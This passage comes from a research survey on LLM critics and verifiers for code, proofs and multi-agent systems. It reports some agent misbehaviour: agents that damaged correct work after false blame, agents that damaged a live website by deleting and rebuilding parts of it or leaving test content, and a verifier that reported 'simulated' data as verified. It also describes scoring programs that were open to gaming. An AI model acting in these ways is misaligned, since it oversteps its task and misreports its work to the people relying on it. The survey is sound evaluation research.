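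Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, made the fix compulsory. The reviewer had to return a final program, either the original draft or a corrected one, and could not run any code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each reviewed both sets of drafts. The numbers of fixes and failures imply these results:

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts broken | Faulty drafts repaired |
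|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 13 of 106 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 106 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 83 | 26 of 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 of 83 | 21 of 33 |

Review by GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent, while review by Claude raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent. A reviewer that must return a program can break a correct draft by trying to fix an error that isn't there, and this risk is greatest when most of the drafts are already correct.

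The prompt may have encouraged such damage, because it also told the reviewer to look for inefficiencies and to return "an improved version" of an incorrect draft. The study had no condition in which the reviewer gave only a verdict, so it can't show how much harm came from requiring a fix. It also doesn't show how often a reviewer needlessly rewrote a correct draft without breaking it.

The danger remains even if the critic leaves the repair to the peer agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 recent models on finished, correct work that later feedback falsely blamed for a failure. Agents damaged the work in up to 60 per cent of runs. The tasks were deliberately difficult because the agents had no access to the facts that would have settled the accusation. A critic's objection to a calculation is usually easier to check, but a peer agent still can't be relied on to discard a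 wrong fix.

### Repairing a proof to find its errors

Requiring a fix can also help a critic notice errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examined how smaller models come to accept faulty proofs of olympiad problems. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. In other cases, it supplied a missing argument itself and then judged the repaired proof instead of the original.

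The "Proof Repair" prompt takes advantage of this habit. It tells the model to act as an editor and work out, for every step, what would need to change if the step were wrong. The verdict is INCORRECT if the model can identify "specific, concrete changes" that the proof needs, and CORRECT if every step is valid as written. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B passed a proof under an ordinary grading prompt after inventing the justification for a central step. Under Proof Repair, it reported that the proof had not covered all the cases.

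Proof Repair was one of 12 specialised prompts that came out of an automated search. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B on 140 faulty proofs. Each prompt directs the model to a different kind of check:

- **Strict Grader** has the model quote a few sentences, analyse them and move on, without filling any gaps itself.
- **Logic Chain Verifier** has it identify the premises of each step and check that the conclusion follows.
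- **False Lemma Verifier** has it look for a simple counterexample to each lemma, a smaller result that the proof states and uses.
- **Extreme Skeptic** has it presume that the proof is wrong and reject it if any doubt remains.

The team counted a catch only if the model's finding matched an error that GPT-5 Mini had marked with the help of a correct proof and a grading guide. Extreme Skeptic, the strictest prompt, found 108 of the 140 errors. Together, the 12 prompts found 137. The search repeatedly refined the prompts to try to catch every error in this set, so the total doesn't measure how well they work on new proofs.

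High coverage also brought false alarms, which individual prompts raised on up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. The team therefore ran a second search for a combination that balanced false alarms against missed errors. The resulting system uses eight prompts across 12 model calls, five of them with the same general grading prompt, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On a benchmark of 1,000 graded proofs, GPT-OSS-120B then had false alarm and missed error rates of 14 per cent each.

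When the researchers merged all the instructions into one prompt instead of using separate calls, the model did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than using the varied set, because repeated calls tended to give inconsistent verdicts on the same proofs.

Proof Repair is not among the final eight prompts. The search may have dropped it because it was too strict, or because other prompts caught the same errors. "Skeptical Grading", which is among the eight, treats fixes in the opposite way. It reserves INCORRECT for a "specific, unfixable flaw" and allows small gaps that a reader could easily fill. But its closing instruction omits the word "unfixable", so a model might still reject a proof for an error it could repair.

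Strict instructions can still mislead stronger models. Naik and colleagues also tested an existing prompt that enforces a strict step-by-step evaluation, and it made models reject many correct proofs. Even at high reasoning effort, it reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and faulty proofs) by 27.3 per cent. The prompt differed from the others in more than one way, so this is not evidence about fixes in particular, but it shows that a 2026 reasoning model's verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of the standard.

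### Errors that a critic cannot repair

The main objection to MASRubric's rule is that a critic may see a real error without knowing how to correct it, as when a solver reports a probability of 1.2. The prompts differ in what the critic should do then:

| Prompt | Critic finds a specific repair | Critic sees an error but no repair |
|---|---|---|
| MASRubric | Flaw, if the repair would change the outcome | Pass |
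| Jin and Chen's longest prompt | NO, followed by the repair | NO, followed by an attempted repair |
| Proof Repair | INCORRECT | No explicit rule |
| Skeptical Grading | CORRECT, if the gap is small and easy to fill | INCORRECT |

The objection has merit because models can often detect errors in problems they would struggle to solve, as the weak models in OSVerify did. Naik and colleagues found that models differed least in how accurately they judged proofs, and more in how consistently they did so. Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 76.6 per cent, against 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger problem solver.

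Models can be much worse at correcting errors than at explaining them. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) tested models on errors in descriptions of molecules. The best of them, o4-mini, scored about 43 per cent for how well its explanations matched those of experts. Its corrections scored less than 4 per cent on two types of error involving the sequence or numbering of parts of a molecule. The model is old and the subject is specialised, so the gap may be a different size in mathematics or code.

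The problem is probably worst on hard tasks. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, reviewers repaired 21 or 26 of the 33 faulty drafts by GPT-5.5, but only 3 of the 10 by Claude Opus 4.7. Claude was the stronger writer, so the problems it failed were probably harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which covers models that correct their own work, similarly proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. Ten drafts are too few to confirm this explanation, and a reviewer that left a faulty draft unchanged may not have noticed the error.

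The same uncertainty affects MASRubric. On the harder half of OlymMATH, just over half of the messages passed the first audit, but the full system solved only 17 of the 100 problems. A single bad message can ruin an answer, so the pass rate can exceed the solve rate even if the critic makes no mistakes. But the critic very likely passed many faulty messages, and the results Wang and colleagues report don't separate errors it missed from errors it detected but couldn't correct.

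Requiring a fix can still be reasonable. A repair is often much easier than a full solution because the critic can keep everything except the faulty step. In the nonagon problem, it only had to replace one angle. The rule does little harm with errors of this kind, but far more when the repair needs a new idea, such as a different strategy for a proof. An objection without a fix is also more useful when a person or a stronger model can take over the work than when it goes back to a solver with the same limitations as the critic.

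A less restrictive rule would let the critic give either a specific correction or a specific demonstration that the work is wrong. For the impossible probability, pointing out that 1.2 is greater than 1 would be enough. For code, the critic could name an input, the output the task requires and the output the program gives. Jin and Chen similarly recommend giving a counterexample and the exact requirement that the code violates. Having to quote the requirement would also make an invented one easier to spot, because the quoted sentence wouldn't be in the task.

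The False Lemma Verifier gives this idea some support. It calls for a counterexample but not a repair, and it had a very low false alarm rate. It also missed many errors, partly because it checks only the lemmas that a proof states explicitly. A more basic limit is that no counterexample exists when a proof relies on a true statement without justifying it, even though that gap may be fatal.

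## Testing whether the error matters

A critic can correctly identify an error and how to fix it, yet still have no good reason to reject the work. Some prompts therefore have the critic label each error by severity. Others, including MASRubric's, have it imagine the correction and predict what would change. If there is something to run, the system can also make the correction and observe the result.

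### Severity labels

Huang and Yang's verifier prompt for Olympiad proofs has two labels for flaws. A critical error breaks the logical chain of the proof. It may be a miscalculation, such as 2 + 3 = 6, or a fallacy, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. If A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0, that conclusion would be 2 > 4. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete or not rigorous enough.

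The label determines what the verifier does next. After a critical error, it skips every later step that relies on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. After a justification gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest of the proof. One report can therefore cover the whole proof, even if the first gap comes early.

The prompt forbids the verifier from correcting errors or filling gaps. The verifier judges how severe an error is by its effect on the argument, so it can reject a proof whose conclusion is true.

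Gaps are harder to grade than errors. Huang and Yang distinguish major gaps, which invalidate a proof if they can't be repaired, from minor ones, which may just be concise writing. But they use a single label for both in their prompt, and they instruct the verifier to judge a solution correct only if every step is rigorously justified.

Huang and Yang give no error rates for the verifier, but they report that over a long period of use it seldom missed a critical error, and they expected a few more runs to catch any it missed. Most of the mistakes they describe were about severity. Some errors it called critical were not, though they almost always needed some revision. It also reported gaps that mathematicians wouldn't regard as gaps, because the missing steps were close to trivial. An optional review step has the model re-examine each reported issue and delete the mistaken ones before the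 solver sees the report.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested Huang and Yang's prompt independently in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a majority vote over five judgements. Their main test set contained 204 human-graded competition proofs. Only 18 per cent of the proofs that the model passed were sound when it used a general-purpose grading prompt, compared with 58 per cent when it used Huang and Yang's. However, the model also rejected 13 per cent of the sound proofs with Huang and Yang's prompt, and almost none with the general one.

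The prompt was much stricter on a second set of solutions, to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. The published figures imply that the model passed about 8 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers, compared with 54 per cent under the general prompt. But it passed only 16 per cent of those with right answers, compared with 75 per cent. Some of these rejections were probably justified, since a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. The prompts differed in many ways, so the results don't show how much the severity labels contributed.

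Another result from Mahdavi and colleagues is a reason to doubt that strong models seldom miss critical errors. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all with critical errors, and passed seven of them. Taking a majority vote over five judgements didn't fix this. However, GPT-5 was probably using a different prompt, and Huang and Yang's system is stricter than a majority vote because it accepts a solution only if the verifier passes it five times out of five.

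*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) grades errors by how much work a repair would take. A model first rewrites the proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A verifier then checks each module in a separate call and puts any error it finds into one of three classes. The examples in the table are invented.

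| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine gap | The justification is missing, and supplying it would take a substantial new argument | "The same argument works for all larger *n*", when the argument uses a property that only small *n* have |
| Acceptable elision | The justification is missing, but the step is correct and routine | Going from "*n*² is even" to "*n* is even" without a proof |
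| Local repair | The justification is wrong, but a small change would put the step right | "*x*² > 0 because *x* is a real number", in a problem where *x* is positive |

The two schemes can classify the same error differently. A wrong sign in a calculation is a critical error under Huang and Yang's definition, which covers any false calculation that breaks the chain of reasoning. Barkallah and colleagues treat fixing a sign as a standard example of a local repair. Their scheme also has no exact category for a false claim that nobody can repair, because it defines a genuine gap as missing justification. The verifier would presumably call such a claim a genuine gap anyway.

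The verifier gives all three classes the verdict INCORRECT, so it reports even an acceptable elision as an error. A further model call, the calibrator, decides which findings count. It compares each one with the original proof, discards those that the rewriting introduced, and grades the original steps under the instruction to be "strict but not pedantic". Users can set a different standard, for instance if they are about to publish a paper and want to hear about minor errors too.

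Barkallah and colleagues tested a version in which the calibrator accepted every finding as true and only matched each one to an original step. On 200 solutions to competition problems, this version did worse than a single model judging the whole solution, whereas the full system did better. This is good evidence that the findings of a module-by-module check need a second look. It is weaker evidence for the three classes, because the calibrator receives each class as a letter and its printed prompt doesn't explain what the letters mean.

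### Imagining the correction

In MASRubric's impact test, Wang and colleagues have the critic make a prediction that is either right or wrong, rather than judge how severe the error is. But to make the prediction, the critic has to redo the work that depends on the faulty step.

Testing whether the error mattered in the nonagon problem took only one more line of arithmetic. Suppose instead that 20 calculations follow the error and the critic gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

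Predicting whether the answer would change is easier than finding the new answer, because a different number usually changes everything calculated from it. Errors that a later step cancels out are harder to judge. Suppose a program charges customers the higher of a €12 minimum fee and a fee based on weight. If an error lowers the weight-based fee from €9 to €7, the customer still pays €12. If it lowers the fee from €14 to €11, the customer pays €2 too little. A critic that assumed every wrong number mattered would raise a false alarm in the first case.

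An agent in the middle of a task may not have a final answer to compare. Suppose a planning agent lists the cases to consider in a counting problem and leaves one out. The final answer will be wrong only if the missing case adds to the count and no later agent notices the omission, so the critic would have to predict what the other agents will do. The mathematics template also accepts a change to the "core conclusion", so the critic could treat the list itself as the conclusion. That would make the test easy to apply, but almost any correction to a plan changes the plan, so the test would no longer separate fatal errors from minor ones.

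Some errors do harm without affecting the answer at all:

- **Security.** A login function can accept and reject the right passwords while storing them all as readable text.
- **Side effects.** A function can find the largest number in a list by sorting the list. It returns the right number, but the rest of the program now has a list in a different order.
- **Reused results.** A solver might claim that every bounded sequence converges and apply this to a sequence that is also increasing. That sequence does converge, so the answer is right. Another agent could then apply the same claim to 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, which is bounded but never converges.

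All three errors would pass MASRubric's impact test. A prompt could instead ask whether the correction affects anything the task requires or another agent might use. This would cover all three examples but give the critic more to predict.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models could judge, without running the code, whether a patch to a software project would pass the project's tests. Models that had to answer in a single call were right in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. They could see a correct reference patch and the relevant tests, neither of which a critic of new work normally has. When Claude Opus 4.5 followed a structured reasoning format, some of its mistakes came from assuming what a function did, although it had been told to trace the execution.

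A model can do better on a program it has been trained on. *Neural Change Prediction* (2026) made many small changes to a program, ran each version, and trained GPT-4.1 on the results. The trained model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy how a single new change would alter the output. But a critic usually hasn't been trained on the program it checks, and anyone who can run the program often enough to train a model can run the corrected version instead of predicting its output.

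These results suggest that a capable model's predictions of impact are useful but too unreliable to settle a close case. The evidence is indirect because neither study tested how well models predict the effects of their own proposed fixes. Newer models may also do better.

### Running the correction

Jin and Chen replaced the prediction with a test. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter acts only when a model answers NO and supplies a corrected program. It runs the original and the corrected program on the benchmark's own tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. Four outcomes are common:

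| Original program | Corrected program | What it suggests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Changes to YES |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke sound code | Changes to YES |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real error | Stays NO |
| Fails | Fails | The additional tests demand too much, or the fix is wrong | The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests, and the model may judge again up to twice after seeing the failures. If the case remains unresolved, the verdict stays NO |

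Jin and Chen don't describe what happens if both programs pass the benchmark's tests but give different outputs on an additional input. That disagreement could be the only sign of a subtle bug.

The constructed function should find the largest sum of *k* consecutive numbers, but it skips the last group of *k*. On the list [1, 2, 9] with *k* = 2, only the corrected version passes, so the filter keeps the verdict NO. If the only test were the list [9, 2, 1], both versions would pass, and the filter would change a correct NO into a wrong YES because the fix made no difference to the test result.

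Jin and Chen applied the filter to the longest of their three prompts, which required an explanation and a fix. The table shows the five models' average error rates as percentages.

| Collection | False alarms before | False alarms after | Missed errors before | Missed errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| MBPP | 69.0 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| QuixBugs | 51.0 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

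False alarms fell for every model on every collection. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, with its false alarm rate on MBPP falling from 90.8 to 23.6 per cent. The rise in missed errors was small. On QuixBugs, the miss rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five models, which is one more program out of 40. Gemini's missed errors fell slightly on HumanEval and MBPP. The filter only changes a NO to a YES, so it can't have caused that fall. The before and after figures must therefore also include some variation between runs.

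The results depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Jin and Chen attribute the additional missed errors on QuixBugs to its tests, which are often shallow enough for some buggy programs to pass. Tests can also be too strict. A correct program should pass the benchmark's own tests, so many of the remaining false alarms probably came from additional tests that checked for something the task didn't require.

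The experiment also gave the filter good tests, which it would often lack in practice. Since the correct programs should pass the benchmark's tests, running those tests without a critic would have avoided nearly all the false alarms. When good tests exist, a critic is most useful for finding errors that the tests miss, but the filter is most likely to reject those findings. The filter is therefore a good safeguard against an over-strict critic, but it can't replace missing tests.

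### Running a counterexample

A system can also test a claimed error without fixing it, by running evidence that the work is wrong. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model that rejects a program must normally submit a short program that generates an input on which the rejected program should fail. The model can run its own experiments, but it can't see the official tests or a reference solution. The evaluation then checks whether the input is a counterexample. If it is, the rejected program is faulty, though the model's explanation of the fault may still be wrong.

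*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for software written by agents. The verifier reports the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee the program violated, but does not suggest a fix. Its final report lists what it did not verify, so that nobody mistakes an unchecked requirement for a satisfied one.

In mathematics, the equivalent is a formal disproof. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of agents that write proofs in Lean. An agent can claim that the statement it has to prove is false, or that it can't be proved because the available definitions and results lack a necessary fact. The system accepts either claim only if Lean can check it. When an agent claims that a fact is missing, the system also tries to prove that fact from what is already available, and rejects the claim if it succeeds.

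*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the programs that score AI agents on several benchmarks, and used execution to separate two grades of finding. For one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, it examined the scoring programs of 82 tasks. A model, the auditor, read each program and reported suspected defects. A second model, the refuter, then tried to dismiss each report, for example because the auditor had misread the code, mistaken intended behaviour for a defect or overstated the severity. Any doubt was enough for the refuter to reject the report.

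The auditor reported 723 defects, of which 158 survived the refuter. The team could turn 70 of these into solutions and run them through the real scoring program. They called a defect "confirmed" only if the solution received the score that the auditor's report implied. Surviving defects that were never run counted as "static". One confirmed defect was in a scoring program that checked only five overall totals in a data-processing task, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

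Of the 70 solutions, 36 confirmed the defect, two refuted it and one failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the team's environment, which left nothing reliable to compare with. The models were therefore right in 36 of the 38 cases where execution gave a clear answer. But the number of scoring programs judged faulty still depended heavily on the standard used, rising from 27 of 82 when only confirmed defects counted to 62 when static ones were included.

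The reasons for rejection support testing impact separately. According to the refuter, 83 per cent of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or overstated the severity, while only 4 per cent contained invented numbers or misread code. If the refuter was right, the auditor mostly described the code accurately but misjudged whether the behaviour was a serious defect. Nobody ran code to check the rejected reports, so some may have described real errors.

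### Rerunning a task with one step corrected

Restarting a failed task from the suspect step is the closest equivalent, in a multi-agent system, to running a corrected program. *DoVer* (2025) divides the record of a run into separate attempts, suggests which step caused each failure, writes a specific edit for that step, and replays the attempt from that point with the edit in place. It then compares the new run with the original on both the final result and a score for partial progress.

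Corrections of this kind can help. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a test on 50 failed runs in which GPT-4o rewrote the step that the paper's method had identified as the cause of failure. When the system continued from the rewritten step, the success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8 per cent. Random edits did much worse, so the improvement did not come merely from changing something.

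A successful rerun still doesn't prove that the correction was responsible, because agents' outputs vary and a second attempt may succeed by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined this with 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on long web tasks. For all three systems, restarting with no feedback worked better than restarting with a critic's feedback or the system's own reflections. Of 181 failed Magentic-One runs, a plain restart rescued 16 (8.8 per cent) and a restart with the critic's feedback rescued eight (4.4 per cent). Few runs succeeded under any method, so the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that the critic's diagnosis helped.

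To measure what a correction contributes, the system has to replay the task with the suspect step unchanged as well. The effect of the correction is then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{step corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step unchanged})$$

*MASIF* (2026) uses this comparison. For each configuration of agents and tasks, researchers sampled 50 failed and 50 successful runs, restored each run to the point just before the suspect step, and continued it once with the step corrected and once with it unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections. In four configurations, correcting the step rescued substantially more failed runs than replaying it unchanged. In another, the MathChat system on school-level mathematics problems, the unchanged replay already rescued 42.1 per cent of failures, and the correction had no clear additional benefit. Without the unchanged replay, those rescues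 would have looked like evidence of fatal errors. The successful runs matter too, because a "correction" can cause a run that was going well to fail.

These comparisons require tasks with known answers, to show which reruns succeeded, and several runs for each suspect step. That makes them impractical for checking every message in a working system, but developers could use them to test a critic in advance. Correcting a step should raise the success rate above that of an unchanged replay if the critic answers YES to the impact question, and leave it about the same if the critic answers NO.

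## What the critic is shown and which model does the checking

Besides writing the prompt, a developer has to decide what the critic can read, whether it can run the work, and which model it uses. In MASRubric's main experiments, the critic read the task and the peer agent's role and latest message. It could not run anything, and it used the same model as the agents under review. A critic for a coding agent might instead receive the lines the agent changed, a transcript of everything it did, or access to the machine where it worked.

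### Seventeen ways to organise a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared these choices broadly in their study of agent harnesses, the software that supplies a coding model's instructions and tools and determines when its work is finished. They tested 17 harness designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported problems in open-source software. Each model normally attempted each task three times under every design.

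Thirteen designs relied on the agent to check its own work. Two told it at the start to run what it had made and read the output, and three reminded it to do so after it edited files. When the agent tried to finish, five others asked it to check its work again, and the remaining three rejected the work and told it to continue.

In the remaining four designs, a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work in a fresh context. It had the task description and could run commands on the agent's machine. If it objected, the agent received the findings, revised its work and finished without another review.

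The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the total cost as a multiple of the cost without any added check.

| Design | Terminal-Bench accuracy | SWE-bench Verified accuracy | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench Verified cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start (2) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
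| Request to check at the end (5) | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 for the most accurate | 1.20 for the most accurate |
| Rejection at the end (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The rejection designs give a rough idea of how much an agent gains just from having to continue. In these designs, the agent received a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place. On SWE-bench Verified, this false message raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average, almost as much as the critics' 5.4. On Terminal-Bench, the critics produced a larger gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.0 for the false message.

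The critics' cost advantage is clearer. A false rejection makes every agent keep working, even when nothing is wrong. In one version, this typically added 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench. A critic sends back only the work it flags, and Qwen3.7-Plus costs a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive coding models in the study.

Small differences in the table mean little, because chance variation between attempts alone could give the difference between two designs a standard error of up to about 3 points. The critics' gains on Terminal-Bench are probably real, but the ranking of the four critics is uncertain. The gains on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on one coding model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 14 to 21 points. Without it, the average gains range from 1.9 to 4.8 points. The team chose some tasks because the models had room to improve on them, so gains on the full benchmarks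 could be smaller.

### Starting from the task or from the agent's claims

Two of the four critics had "task-first" instructions. They listed everything the task required, weighted each requirement from 1 to 3 by importance, and considered where a solution that looked right could still be wrong. They then tested each requirement.

The other two had "claim-guided" instructions, which add the agent's work to the list of things to test. For each change, the critic identifies what it assumes and what it could break. The critic also looks for places where the agent claimed success, skipped a check or chose one reading of an ambiguous requirement. It then tries to disprove each claim.

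Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts customers by surname and reports that it has tested the program. A task-first critic would run the program on its own examples. A claim-guided critic would also consider what the agent had tested. If the agent had tried only three customers, all with different surnames, the critic might try two with the same surname. Considering the agent's tests gives the claim-guided critic a better idea of where to look, but also makes it more likely to adopt the agent's view of the problem.

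| What the critic saw | Instructions | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes and transcript | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Changes and transcript | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Task-first instructions did better in three of the four comparisons, but never by more than 1.5 points. One of those three results depends on measuring gain over the baseline rather than final accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes had a baseline of 56.8 per cent, compared with 55.1 for the other designs. Its final accuracy was 62.7 per cent, compared with 62.0 for its task-first counterpart. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer either set of instructions.

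Both sets reverse MASRubric's presumption of validity. The critic may approve the work only if a check it ran shows that the requirements are met. Reading the code without noticing a fault is not enough, and an inconclusive check counts against the work. This standard suits a critic that can run the work, because it can often resolve doubts by testing. A critic that can only read would probably raise many false alarms under the same rule.

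### The changes or the full record

A transcript shows the critic what the agent tried, what it assumed and which checks it skipped. It also exposes the critic to the agent's arguments for its solution and gives it more to read. In the harness study, adding the transcript raised the critics' gains on Terminal-Bench by about 2.5 points under both sets of instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the gain under the task-first instructions by 2.7 points and raised the gain under the claim-guided instructions by 1.0. Critics that read the transcript cost 29 to 43 per cent more to run.

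Zhang and colleagues also tested claim-guided critics on 18 visual tasks, such as making a playable game or an interactive model of a lamp. Human raters compared each result with one made without an added check, without knowing which was which. The net preference for the checked results, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, was 21.2 points when the critic saw only the changes and 13.2 when it also saw the transcript. Much of this preference came from one coding model, Qwen3.8-Max. Without it, the figures are about 11 and 4 points.

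The team recommends giving the critic the task and the changes by default, which is reasonable for coding because the critic can inspect the finished program. In other work, the evidence of an error may exist only in the record of the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

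The annotating model estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 per cent of the runs. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, so the true share could be much lower. The sample also included only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms the judge would raise in successful ones.

Some of these failures show why a critic needs the user's original request. In ten runs, a managing agent gave the others a garbled or different version of the task, and they answered the wrong question. A critic that received only the manager's version would have checked the answer against the wrong task too.

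### A fresh context

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation has all the reasoning behind its answer in context, which may make it more likely to defend that answer. A fresh context removes that influence, but the harness study can't show how much this helps, because its critic was also a different model from the agents.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, made a more direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one that left out the original request. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct, was 28.6 per cent in the new conversation and 27.1 per cent in the original. The difference was not statistically significant.

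These figures should be treated with caution because the study has one author and a small set of artefacts. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Nobody can verify whether the remaining records of same-model reviews are accurate, because they don't include the model's raw output.

Withholding the request from reviewers that used other models had no consistent effect. It raised the F1 scores of the two weaker models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered the strongest model's by 0.2. Song did not test these differences for significance. A critic looking for fatal errors usually needs the request. Without it, the critic could not know, for example, that a function for deleting an account should also delete the user's files.

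A fresh context is still a sensible default because it adds little overhead and lets the developer choose exactly which parts of the earlier work the critic sees.

### Permission to run the work

All four critics in the harness study could run the work, which let them try cases the agent had overlooked. In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. In all of the agent's tests, the address came before the date. The critic tried a line with the date first, saw that the pattern missed it, and reported the example. The agent corrected the pattern. Without a critic, the same model made the same mistake and failed the task.

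But running the work takes time. In another task, the critic correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before completing the repair.

Tests can also damage the work. Two agents failed a website-deployment task because they damaged their work while checking it. One deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and the other left test content on the live pages. To prevent this, the critic's prompt forbids any change to the work and tells the critic to put its test files in a temporary folder.

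The study didn't test a critic that could only read the work, so it doesn't show how much running the work helped. The closest comparison comes from the visual tasks, where two versions gave the critic a viewing tool and required it to look at the finished result. This raised the net preference by 2.6 points when the critic otherwise saw only the changes, and by 8.4 points when it also had the transcript. One possible reason for the larger gain is that a critic with the transcript relied on the agent's description unless it had to look for itself.

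### More rounds or more critics

Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of review on Terminal-Bench, using the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes. They tried more rounds, in which the critic reviewed the work again after a revision, and more critics, which reviewed the same version separately. When there were several critics, an objection from any of them sent the work back to the agent.

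| Review | Accuracy (%) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7 | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6 | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1 | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4 | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8 | $0.62 |

Most of the benefit of extra rounds came from the second round. Using four critics was nearly as accurate as using four rounds and cost 19 per cent less. The critics cost about $0.14 per attempt in both cases, but with four rounds the agent had to resume work after each objection.

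The effect of a second round varied greatly between models. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5 to 70.2 per cent but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7 to 58.3. A critic in a later round receives its previous checklist, which could lead it to repeat an earlier mistake. The prompt therefore includes instructions to work out the requirements again from the task, rerun the tests that failed, and recheck the most important items that passed.

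### Whether the critic should be a different model

A model that misunderstands a theorem when it solves a problem may misunderstand it again when it checks the solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined this problem with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from the same model family (such as Qwen3), and answers from other families. Their measure of success was

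$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

This is how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, with no limit on attempts. Suppose a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones, 82 per cent of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the gain is only 9 points.

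Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Strong solvers were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from two older families. MASRubric may have a similar weakness because it uses the same model to solve and to check, although the stored criteria give the critic information that the solver didn't have.

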